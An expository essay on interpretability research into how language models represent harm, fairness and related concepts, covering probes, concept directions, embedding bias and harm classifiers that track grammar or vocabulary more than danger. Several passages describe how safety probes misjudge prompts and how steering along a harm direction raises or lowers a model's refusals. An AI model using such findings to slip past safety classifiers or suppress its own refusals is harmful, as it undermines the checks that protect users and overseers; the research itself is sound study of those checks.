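# What a language model's concepts of harm, fairness, consent and trust are made of, and how to find out

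## Concepts inside a model, and what would count as contamination

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it, and most of the models people use are then trained further to act as assistants. Nobody writes a definition of harm, fairness, consent or trust into the program at any stage, but the model still answers questions about these concepts and refuses some requests because of them. To find out how, researchers study the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes one approach, concept-based interpretability, which starts from a human concept and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it.

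A classifier's harm score can correspond poorly to actual harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the internal numbers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. When harmless requests kept the grammar of a harmful one ("How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb"), the classifier recognized only about a fifth of them as harmless. After they were reworded, it recognized 96%. The score therefore depended more on an instruction's grammar than on its danger.

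It is less clear where the grammar came from. The model may have learned from text a concept of harm that includes a certain way of phrasing instructions, or the classifier alone may have picked up the phrasing because the harmful examples in its training set happened to share it. Later evidence is mixed on how much such classifiers detect beyond wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that they clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but that on an independent set they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

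### Activations, directions and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the list. Wang and colleagues write the revision at layer *l* for token *t* as

$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

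Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer adds to the running list *h*, which is called the residual stream. The value of *h* at one layer for one piece of text is an activation. The last token can draw on every token before it, so researchers often use its activation as a summary of the whole text.

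An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, so that texts in which the concept is more strongly present lie further along it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, find such directions in a simple way. They average the activations for some 200 short scenarios that involve a moral concept, subtract the average for contrasting scenarios, and scale the difference to length one. This gives a concept direction *v*, and a new text's score on the concept is the projection of its activation onto *v*:

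$$s = v^{\top} h = \sum_i v_i h_i$$

For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of (2, 1) would give a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form holds that some concepts correspond approximately to directions. Researchers have found plenty of evidence for it, including single directions that predict sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The strong form extends the claim to all or nearly all concepts. Braun calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, because some concepts share a direction and others lie along curved surfaces. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis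 Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. A direction for a concept like fairness is therefore an approximation, and researchers have to check how good it is.

Even where the approximation is good, directions interfere with each other. A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks how this can work. The network stores concepts along nearly perpendicular directions, and the resulting interference is tolerable because only a few concepts are active at any moment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five concepts in a plane, whose directions form a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, the score on either is 1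 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, with the extra 0.31 coming entirely from the neighbour. High-dimensional spaces have much more room, because the number of directions that fit with every pairwise overlap below a fixed small amount grows exponentially with the dimension.

The researchers who studied the toy networks thought it very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Others have since extracted millions of interpretable directions from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than that. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites this as direct evidence of superposition in a real language model.

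The crowding matters for anyone who asks what a concept is made of. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, write an activation as a mixture,

$$x = \alpha v_0 + \sum_i \beta_i v_i$$

where *v*₀ is the true direction of the concept and the other *v*ᵢ belong to everything else in the text. If a researcher now subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, the result is

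$$\mu = \Delta\alpha\, v_0 + \sum_i \Delta\beta_i\, v_i$$

where Δ stands for the difference between the two averages. The sum on the right vanishes only if the two sets of examples are, on average, alike in everything except the concept. If the harmful examples are also blunter, or more often begin with "How to", then bluntness and "How to" end up in μ. In their simulation Bhattarai and Alhanai could measure how closely μ matched *v*₀, because they had chosen *v*₀ themselves. In a real model nobody knows *v*₀. Foreign matter can therefore get in at two places: the researcher's μ may depart from the model's *v*₀, and the model's *v*₀ may depart from what people mean by the word.

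### How text can shape a concept

Well before the present type of language model existed, researchers knew that a learned concept can differ from its human meaning. They were working with word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Embeddings rely on linguists' distributional hypothesis, that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. A word's vector therefore reflects the words that appear around it, whether or not they have anything to do with its meaning.

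In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined an embedding trained on Google News text, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They took ten pairs of words, such as *she–he* and *mother–father*, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and they took this as the gender direction. When occupations were ordered along the *she–he* difference alone, *homemaker* and *nurse* were at the *she* end and *maestro* and *skipper* at the *he* end. An occupation's position correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it was. In a second embedding, trained on a general web crawl with a different algorithm, the occupations fell in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern was not specific to one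 news corpus or one algorithm.

The average effect is modest. Across 327 occupations, the absolute cosine with the gender direction averaged 0.08, while two random directions in 300 dimensions would give about 0.05. (The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.) Which words fall at the extremes is better evidence than the average.

The same paper has a measure of how much of the similarity between two words comes from gender. One removes the gender part from both word vectors, rescales them to length one, and sees how far their similarity falls. If the cosine between the two words is *p* before the removal and *q* after it, the share that comes from gender is

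$$1 - \frac{q}{p}$$

Gender accounts for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*, but 2% of the similarity between *footballer* and *football*, although both of these words lean male. The measure can therefore distinguish similarity that rests on gender from similarity that doesn't, even when the two look alike from outside.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, took a test from psychology as their starting point. The Implicit Association Test measures associations that people hold without necessarily reporting them, and the three researchers looked for the same associations in an embedding of ordinary web text. Their method compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their closeness to two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word *w* one computes *s(w, A, B)*, its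 average cosine with the words in A minus its average cosine with those in B. The effect size is then

$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in X}\, s(x,A,B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y\in Y}\, s(y,A,B)}{\mathrm{std}_{t\in X\cup Y}\, s(t,A,B)}$$

When the targets were first names and the attributes were pleasant and unpleasant words, European-American names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same with larger word lists. The direction of such effects is more certain than their size, because later work cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) proved that the test systematically overestimates bias.

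Counting explicit phrases may not be enough to predict which such associations a word picks up. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention what they find unusual, so a simple count would associate nurses with men. The embedding nevertheless places *nurse* nearer to *woman*, because it draws on all the contexts in which the word appears.

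Harm and consent are harder cases than occupations because they depend more on the situation than on individual words. In Braun's example, "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking", a fixed vector for *idiot* would mislead. Current models compute their vectors in context and can in principle tell the joke from the insult, but they learn to do so from the same kind of text. Yu and colleagues looked for directions for five moral concepts and found all five in each of the seven base models they tested, which had learned from text alone, before any assistant training. Some of these directions may separate examples only weakly, since the threshold that every combination of model and concept passed was an AUROC of 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

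### Four kinds of component

If a researcher discovers that something other than harm contributes to a direction for harm, the interpretation depends on what that other thing is.

One component of a model's concept of harm may be suffering. In the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues split the direction for care, the moral concern with harm to others, into finer parts, some of which responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. Components of this sort are constitutive. Nobody would want to remove them, because a concept that left out suffering would not be a concept of harm.

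A correlated cue, by contrast, appears with the concept in the training data but isn't part of it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. In text, a group's name can be this kind of cue. People who abuse a group usually name it, so the name alone may raise a toxicity score.

Assistant training teaches a model to refuse some requests, most of them harmful, but on present evidence the tendency to refuse stays fairly distinct from the concept of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that further training to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how models represented the harmfulness of those instructions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a cosine of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, which puts them about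 81° apart. A careless method can still mix the two, since anyone who contrasts refused requests with answered ones and labels the difference "harm" will get a direction with a good deal of refusal in it.

Refusal would then be an extraction artefact, a component that comes from the researcher's examples and is not part of the model's own concept. Such artefacts are easy to produce. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, for example, contrasts collections of harmful prompts with everyday instructions from a public dataset, so any other difference between the two, such as length, topic or phrasing, can also enter the direction. Braun used seven prompt formats to extract directions for the same behaviours from one Llama model, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At 0.07, two directions meant to represent the same behaviour are almost perpendicular. He suggests that this is partly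 because some formats include the answer in the example and others don't, and the model's processing differs before and after answering. Yet the directions were, on average, about equally effective at changing the model's behaviour, so a direction can work even if it largely reflects the prompt format.

Correlated cues and the products of assistant training contaminate a model's concept if the model uses them when it applies the concept and they should not count towards it. Constitutive components are not contamination, and neither are extraction artefacts, although an artefact may ruin an experiment. Deciding what should not count requires a standard from outside the model, because nothing in the geometry distinguishes proper components from foreign ones.

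Bolukbasi and colleagues were unusually explicit about their standard for contamination. They wanted to keep gender associations that hold by definition, as between *queen* and *female*, and to remove stereotyped ones, as between *receptionist* and *female*. To see where people draw the line, they generated 150 analogies to *she–he* from the embedding and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. Seventy-two analogies received at least five votes as appropriate, among them *sister–brother* and *ovarian cancer–prostate cancer*, and 29 received at least five votes as stereotypes, for example *sewing–carpentry*. Because the standard is explicit, critics can challenge specific choices, such as using only workers based in the United States, or setting the threshold at five votes when three or eight could have produced a different list.

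Whether refusal counts as contamination also depends on how harm is defined, even though the model's activations are the same under either definition. If harm means damage to somebody's interests, a tendency to refuse doesn't belong in the concept. But a company might define a harmful request as one that its assistant ought to decline, and then refusal is close to the definition.

### A disputed standard

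For *queen* most people would accept a dictionary. For harm and fairness they disagree, and so do the psychologists who study moral judgment.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, holds that people make moral judgments based on several partly separate concerns, each rooted in a different evolutionary problem. The standard version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A recent revision splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (everyone gets what they have earned), which makes six. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, which hold communities together.

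Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend a rival account, the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that moral judgments of every sort largely come down to perceived harm by one party to another. When people condemn an act that seems to have no victim, they tend to perceive one anyway. The data do not clearly favour either account. Yu and colleagues report that studies often recover several dimensions, but that these dimensions correlate.

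Whether a result counts as contamination depends on which theory the auditor uses. Suppose a model gives a high harm score to a description of someone secretly desecrating a grave, which nobody ever discovers, and further tests show that a component for sanctity raised the score. Under moral foundations theory, this looks like one foundation influencing the measure of another, and an auditor might well report it as contamination. Schein and Gray would expect this result in a model that had learned the concept of harm from people, because people do perceive harm in desecration. An auditor who follows them could still object that people ought not to perceive harm there, but that objection would rely on an ethical standard, which neither theory supplies.

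Research on models also uses the word "harm" for more than one thing. The harm direction in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and in GPT-OSS about 82% of it lies outside the space that the moral foundations span. The overlap is larger in OLMo-3, another open model. So a direction for dangerous requests and a direction for the moral concern with hurting people may have little in common, and a component that doesn't belong in one could be an essential part of the other.

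Standards also change over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. He said they spread outwards, to new kinds of case, and downwards, to milder ones. Bullying once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Later uses include bullying at work and online, and sometimes don't require repetition or intent. A model trained on decades of text learns from both the older and the later uses. Whether it is wrong to score a single rude email as bullying depends on which year's definition the auditor uses, and probably on who labels the examples.

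### Is a composite concept simply a concept?

Perhaps, though, there is no pure concept of harm against which to judge a model's. Since Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game", many philosophers and psychologists have held that everyday concepts consist of overlapping resemblances, with no single defining core. Models' concepts seem to be similar. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) breaks harmfulness into 55 subconcepts, such as employment scams, and finds a direction for each. If people's concept of harm is also a mixture, it seems wrong to criticize a model's concept for being one.

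The objection is right that value concepts are mixtures, and finding several components in one does not show that anything is wrong with it. But some of those components may still be faulty. People who judged a request dangerous would withdraw that judgment if they learned they had based it on the request's grammar, but not if they had based it on the fact that somebody would suffer. We can make this distinction without assuming that a pure concept exists.

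A better version of the objection is that cues can be evidence. A doctor who sees a rash reasonably suspects measles before any test has come back, and a model may likewise treat a group's name as a sign of possible abuse when it has little else to go on. But a cue should lose its influence once the thing it points to can be checked directly, as the rash does when a reliable test comes back negative. A model that processes a request for a bread recipe has the whole request available. The grammar adds no information about the danger, and if it still changes the model's judgment, that is an error.

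Some cases fall in between. Braun points out that toxicity and negative sentiment may be inherently entangled, because toxic text is usually negative. Two concepts are entangled when their directions overlap, so that a change along one also changes the score on the other. A toxicity direction with no negativity in it might be purer but worse at finding toxic text. A general rule probably can't settle such cases without a decision about what the concept is for.

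### What an audit has to establish

Showing that a concept is contaminated requires a standard for what counts as contamination and evidence of four facts: the component is present, the model uses it, it came from training, and it changes the model's judgments. None of these facts follows from the one before it.

A component's presence is the easiest to show. Researchers can compare texts that differ only in the suspected component and check whether the concept score changes. But the score can change without any effect on the model's behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, detect correlations rather than causal variables, and Bhattarai and Alhanai concede that the clean separations they measure may be "merely geometric properties" that the model never uses. To show that the model uses a component, researchers have to intervene on it and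 observe a change in the model's behaviour.

Researchers trace the component to training to rule out their own examples as its source and to find out which stage of training produced it. The stage matters because changing the pretraining text would not fix a component that assistant training had introduced. The stages can have opposite effects. When Yu and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions, the separation of care had grown in Llama-3.1-8B, while the separation of all five foundations had shrunk in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

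The word-embedding studies show how much can be learned without evidence of an effect on judgments. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that the vectors for occupations contained gender, and two embeddings trained on different text agreed, which made ordinary writing the likely source. To illustrate the damage, they described a hypothetical search engine that ranks one student's web page above another's for a query about computer science, when the pages differ only in that the higher one has the name John and the lower one has the name Mary.

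## Reading a concept with a probe, and what the probe may be reading instead

To show that a component is present in a concept, researchers first need a way to measure the concept, and most use a probe. A probe for harm takes the model's activation on a text and returns a number, and anyone with a few hundred labelled examples can build one. On many collections of harmful and harmless requests, a probe will separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it may do so while responding little or not at all to harm itself.

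### Two recipes

The simpler recipe is the difference of means, which Yu and colleagues used for their moral concepts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, write it as

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the examples that have the concept and μ⁻ the average of those that don't. A new activation *x* gets the score θᵀ*x*, and nothing needs training.

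The other recipe is to train a linear classifier, usually by logistic regression. The classifier assigns each text a probability of having the concept,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top}x + b)}}$$

and an algorithm searches for the weights *w* and the offset *b* that minimize

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^{\top}x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for examples with the concept and −1 for the others. The first term penalizes examples that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The second keeps the weights small, which matters when activations have thousands of coordinates and there are only hundreds of examples. Researchers usually rescale every coordinate beforehand, to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that no coordinate dominates just because its numbers are large. The vector *w* then serves as the concept direction.

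Logistic regression takes every example into account, so, as Braun notes, it can find a better boundary that the two averages alone would not reveal. But its *w* may tilt away from the concept's direction. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where the directions for truth and an unrelated property are not quite perpendicular. Variation in the unrelated property then changes the truth score, and logistic regression compensates by tilting *w* away from the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, as long as the unrelated property is equally common among the true and the false examples.

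Tilting the probe's direction somewhat away from the difference of means, θ, is useful for classifying more examples of the same kind. Marks and Tegmark do this by scoring an activation *x* with θᵀΣ⁻¹*x* instead of θᵀ*x*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. This gives less weight to axes along which members of the same group differ a lot.

Probes fitted by different methods can be equally successful and still have quite different components. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applies all three methods to the same task, predicting whether a model will follow the system's instruction or the user's. Each method separated the two outcomes cleanly, but the directions had little in common. The average absolute cosine was 0.02 between the plain and the corrected difference of means, 0.07 between the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between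 the corrected difference and logistic regression.

### Layer, token and contrast set

Both recipes also require choosing a layer. A common practice is to try every layer and keep the best, but this overstates the probe's performance if the same examples are used to choose the layer and test the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* avoids this by choosing the layer on training examples only. The best layer varied widely with the prompts in the training set, from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B.

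Marks and Tegmark have some causal evidence about which token's activations to probe. They ran Meta's LLaMA-2-13B on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same sentence about Chicago, swapping in the saved activations one at a time to see which ones moved the model's answer from false towards true. One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement, including the punctuation mark, and seemed to summarize the statement. When they used the last word's activation instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so that those ending in "China" were close together whether or not they were true. Other researchers average activations over the last few tokens or the whole prompt.

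The contrast set (the examples that lack the concept) probably matters most, because any other average difference between the two groups also enters θ. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured the effect of this choice for a different concept, a model's awareness that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six phrasings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use, then extracted a direction for each of the 36 possible pairs in ten models. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A researcher who had tried only one pair would have found a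 direction that was almost perfectly reproducible across tasks but mostly reflected the phrasing.

### A worked example

Suppose a model represents harm and phrasing on two perpendicular axes. Harm adds 1 along the first axis, and imperative phrasing ("Write a …") adds 3 along the second. Among a researcher's examples, 90% of the harmful texts and 40% of the harmless ones are commands. The average harmful activation is then (1, 2.7), the average harmless one is (0, 1.2), and the difference of means is

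$$(1,\ 2.7) - (0,\ 1.2) = (1,\ 1.5)$$

The squared length of this direction is 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. Phrasing accounts for 2.25 of that, or 69%, although the model's own harm axis has no phrasing component. The table gives the scores of the four kinds of text after scaling each direction to length one. Its last column uses the covariance correction.

| Text | Activation | Difference of means | With covariance correction |
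|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | (1, 3) | 3.05 | 1.61 |
| Harmless command | (0, 3) | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Harmful statement | (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Harmless statement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On the difference of means, a harmless command scores 2.50 and a harmful statement only 0.55. The AUROC hardly reflects this problem, because 90% of the harmful texts are commands, which outscore every harmless text. The other 10% are statements, which outscore only the 60% of harmless texts that are also statements. On new examples from the same source, the AUROC is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. On a test set of only harmful statements and harmless commands, it would be 0.

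For the corrected scores, we assume random variation with a variance of 0.25 along each axis. Within the groups, activations vary much more along the phrasing axis (an average variance of 1.74) than along the harm axis (0.25), because both groups mix commands with statements. Dividing each coordinate of the difference by the variance along that axis gives about (4, 0.86), which reduces the share of phrasing from 69% to about 4%.

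The correction fails when the cue and the concept coincide completely, because no calculation on such examples can separate the two. If every harmful example were a command and every harmless one a statement, the difference of means would be (1, 3). Both axes would vary equally little within the groups, so the correction would leave the direction unchanged, and phrasing would account for 90% of its squared length.

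Real probes can have the same weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares ordinary trained classifiers with classifiers built to detect things that accompany a concept but aren't necessary to it. It reports that the ordinary classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on these things.

### Probes for harmful requests

Wang and colleagues, whose bread recipes were classified as harmful, first trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven instruction-tuned models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The training examples came from one public set of harmful prompts and from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on other prompts from the same two sources, but they detected at most 43% of the harmful prompts from two other sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and in one case none.

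A classifier that detected harm itself should not depend so heavily on the dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a naive Bayes classifier that counts only words and short word sequences, without using activations. Its accuracy within a dataset ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%, so vocabulary alone is enough for high accuracy there.

Classifiers for models other than Llama-3.1-8B also misjudged harmless prompts with the grammar of harmful ones. GPT-4o had produced these cleaned prompts, and across three models and eight combinations of datasets, the classifiers called only 8% to 37% of them harmless. After rewording, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Single words also misled the classifiers, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Using a different layer, or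 a small neural network instead of the linear classifier, made little difference. Using base models also made little difference, so assistant training is unlikely to be the cause.

A probe's dependence on particular words isn't always a fault. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe in Google's Gemma-2-2B back to earlier layers and finds that a small set of components responding to particular derogatory words explains most of the probe's confidence. Slurs are good evidence of toxicity, and many people would count them as part of it, but they are poor evidence when a text quotes a slur to object to it.

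When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but the test used the original prompts from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and a similar collection, which word counts can also sort. The cleaned prompts would have been a harder test, though some may read unnaturally, because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded like the original words. One example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rewriting such a prompt makes it both more natural and less like a harmful request, and either change could have helped the classifier.

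*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports more favourable results. Its probes were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, so that a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Each probe was tested on a type of prompt left out of its training. In four base models the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. Wang and colleagues' classifiers did badly on the safe XSTest prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from training on the contrast set, where alarming words appear equally in both groups and so could not help a probe tell them apart.

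The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, which other researchers had written by a different method. The probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, with a margin of only 0.03 in Llama-3.1-8B. Cut-offs carried over even less well. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because toxic prompts in OR-Bench get lower scores overall. A similar shift could explain some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues observed. They measured accuracy at a fixed cut-off, and accuracy can fall steeply when all the scores shift, even if harmful prompts still tend to rank above harmless ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can show whether the ranking got worse or the scores only shifted.

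### Harm directions during the training of OLMo 3

In *harmfulness directions in olmo* (June 2026), Daniele Pace, Bryan Maruyama and Lorenzo Pacchiardi applied AUROC to the same cleaned prompts at 39 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo 3 7B. The checkpoints run from the network with random starting weights, through pretraining, to the finished assistant.

The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset that sorts harm into categories, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. The three researchers used the seven most common harm categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. They took 1,000 prompts from each category for training and about 150 for testing, and also combined the categories into a general harm class. At every checkpoint, they computed the difference of means at layer 15, which had given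 the highest AUROC for general harm in the finished assistant.

On test prompts from the same sources, AUROC was very high even near initialization. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but its activations still depend on which tokens the text contains, so a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts if they use different words.

A language model then rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. In some categories, the AUROC of early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, which is still above chance. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even at initialization, so some cue had survived the rewriting. AUROC was also suspiciously high at some early checkpoints for harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct, a separate dataset.

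The results looked as they should only when the harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench were compared with their own cleaned versions, which share their grammar. In that comparison, the untrained network was close to chance, and the AUROC rose more or less steadily with training. This suggests that training produces something that ranks a harmful request above a harmless one with the same grammar, and that Wang and colleagues' low accuracies understate what the activations contain. With the paraphrased versions, the early values were high again, because the harmless prompts differed from the harmful ones in sentence form.

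Two further checks were partly reassuring. With randomly assigned labels, the AUROC averaged 0.51 over 20 runs, but the scores varied more at later checkpoints, so a single run could do well by luck. Unlike the harm directions, a truth direction tested on simple statements about cities did not start near the maximum score. The method therefore does not always inflate early scores, but it is unclear whether the difference comes from the concept or the dataset.

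The study also compared each category's direction with the direction for general harm. The cosines between them changed sharply within about the first thousand training steps and then stayed nearly flat for the rest of pretraining, and the seven category directions never merged into one. Violence and non-violent crime remained close to the general direction, and financial crime and drug abuse often did too. Discrimination was further away, and hate speech and especially privacy were the outliers.

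Some of this structure may come from the data. Comparisons between the categories showed part of the same arrangement in the untrained network, where only vocabulary and format could have produced it. All seven directions also subtract an average of Alpaca prompts, which pushes them together. Suppose the averages for violence, privacy and Alpaca were three perpendicular vectors of equal length *r*, with no relation to each other at all. The cosine between the violence and privacy directions would still be

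$$\frac{(v - a)^{\top}(p - a)}{\lVert v - a \rVert\, \lVert p - a \rVert} = \frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2}\,r \cdot \sqrt{2}\,r} = 0.5$$

A moderate cosine between the probe directions for two kinds of harm is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as related. Differences between cosines are more informative, and privacy's lower similarity to the other kinds of harm is harder to explain this way.

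The largest change of direction between neighbouring checkpoints came at the start of assistant training, when the base model learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The change appeared in every category and largely persisted into the finished assistant. The directions for privacy and hate speech also moved somewhat closer to the direction for general harm at this point. The researchers don't know how many training steps separate the two checkpoints, so the shift may look more sudden than it was.

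It may also have little to do with harm. The average activation of the harmless prompts tended to move at the same points in training as the averages of the harmful ones, which suggests that the whole space was changing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found something similar for distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation turned the safety direction by 30° to 35°, but it turned directions for unrelated properties of the prompts about as much.

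Finally, the OLMo researchers tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs. They steered the finished assistant with directions from six checkpoints and used another model to count refusals. Without steering, the assistant refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make its answers incoherent. The effects were more predictable with directions from about 100,000 training steps onward, and much stronger with directions from after assistant training. Steering towards harm sometimes raised the refusal rate to almost 100%, while steering the other way lowered it only modestly.

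The three researchers take this asymmetry to mean that perceived harm is only one of the things that lead to refusal, which fits the evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. The starting rate probably also contributes, since 31% can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. The earliest directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly but gave no reliable control over refusals, so we can infer little from a high AUROC about what the model uses.

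### Commands and statements

A single author's post on an online forum tests grammar more directly. The author took 15 pairs of short phrases, each with one refusal and one agreement, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and used the main axis of the differences between them as a direction. The experiment covered nine models from five families, ranging from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B.

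The test material consisted of 20 matched quadruplets. In one of them, a command asks for a tutorial on making a bomb and another asks for one on making a candle. The remaining two texts are plain statements about what bombs and candles are. After scoring all 80 texts on the direction, the author used an analysis of variance to compare the effect of register (command or statement) with that of content (harmful or neutral). The measure was partial eta squared,

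$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where *SS* is a sum of squared deviations. It gives the share of the variation that an effect accounts for after setting the other effects aside.

It averaged 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content across the nine models. Register had a statistically significant effect in all nine models, and content did in five. In 77% of the quadruplets, the neutral text scored higher than the harmful one. The author concludes that the direction mostly measures how much a text resembles a typical instruction.

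That conclusion may well be right about this direction, but the direction may not be the model's concept of harm. It comes from phrases of refusal and agreement, and neither "I can't" nor "Of course" concerns danger. The two phrases also differ grammatically, so the direction could easily reflect grammar instead. The sample is also small, with 20 quadruplets written by one person.

The author anticipated part of this objection and built a second direction from 20 pairs of commands that differed only in content, such as creating ransomware and creating a screensaver. Register still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006. This is surprising because both commands in a pair have the same register, so subtracting one from the other should cancel it. The method may explain this result. The main axis of a set of differences follows whatever varies most among them, such as topic, and can miss a smaller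 component that all the pairs share. A plain average of the 20 differences would have been a fairer test. The activations were also averaged over all the words of each text, and commands and statements differ in many words, so register might strongly affect scores on almost any direction. Scoring the same 80 texts on random directions would show how large this effect is.

The post therefore supports a narrower claim than readers might infer from its numbers, because a direction can rank texts similarly across many models and still mostly track grammar. Wang and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method and thousands of prompts, and their study deserves more weight.

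### Telling an artefact from contamination

Balancing the cue and extracting the direction again is the most direct way to find out whether phrasing came from the researcher's examples or from the model. In the worked example, if half of each group are commands, the difference of means is (1, 0) and a harmless command scores 0, which shows that phrasing was an extraction artefact.

But suppose the model's own harm direction is (1, 0.3), perhaps because harm and commands often appeared together in its training text. Balanced examples will then give (1, 0.3), and a harmless command will still score 0.86, against 1.04 for a harmful statement. Balancing does not remove the command component, so it belongs to the model's direction. Whether it counts as contamination still depends on how the model uses it and on the chosen standard.

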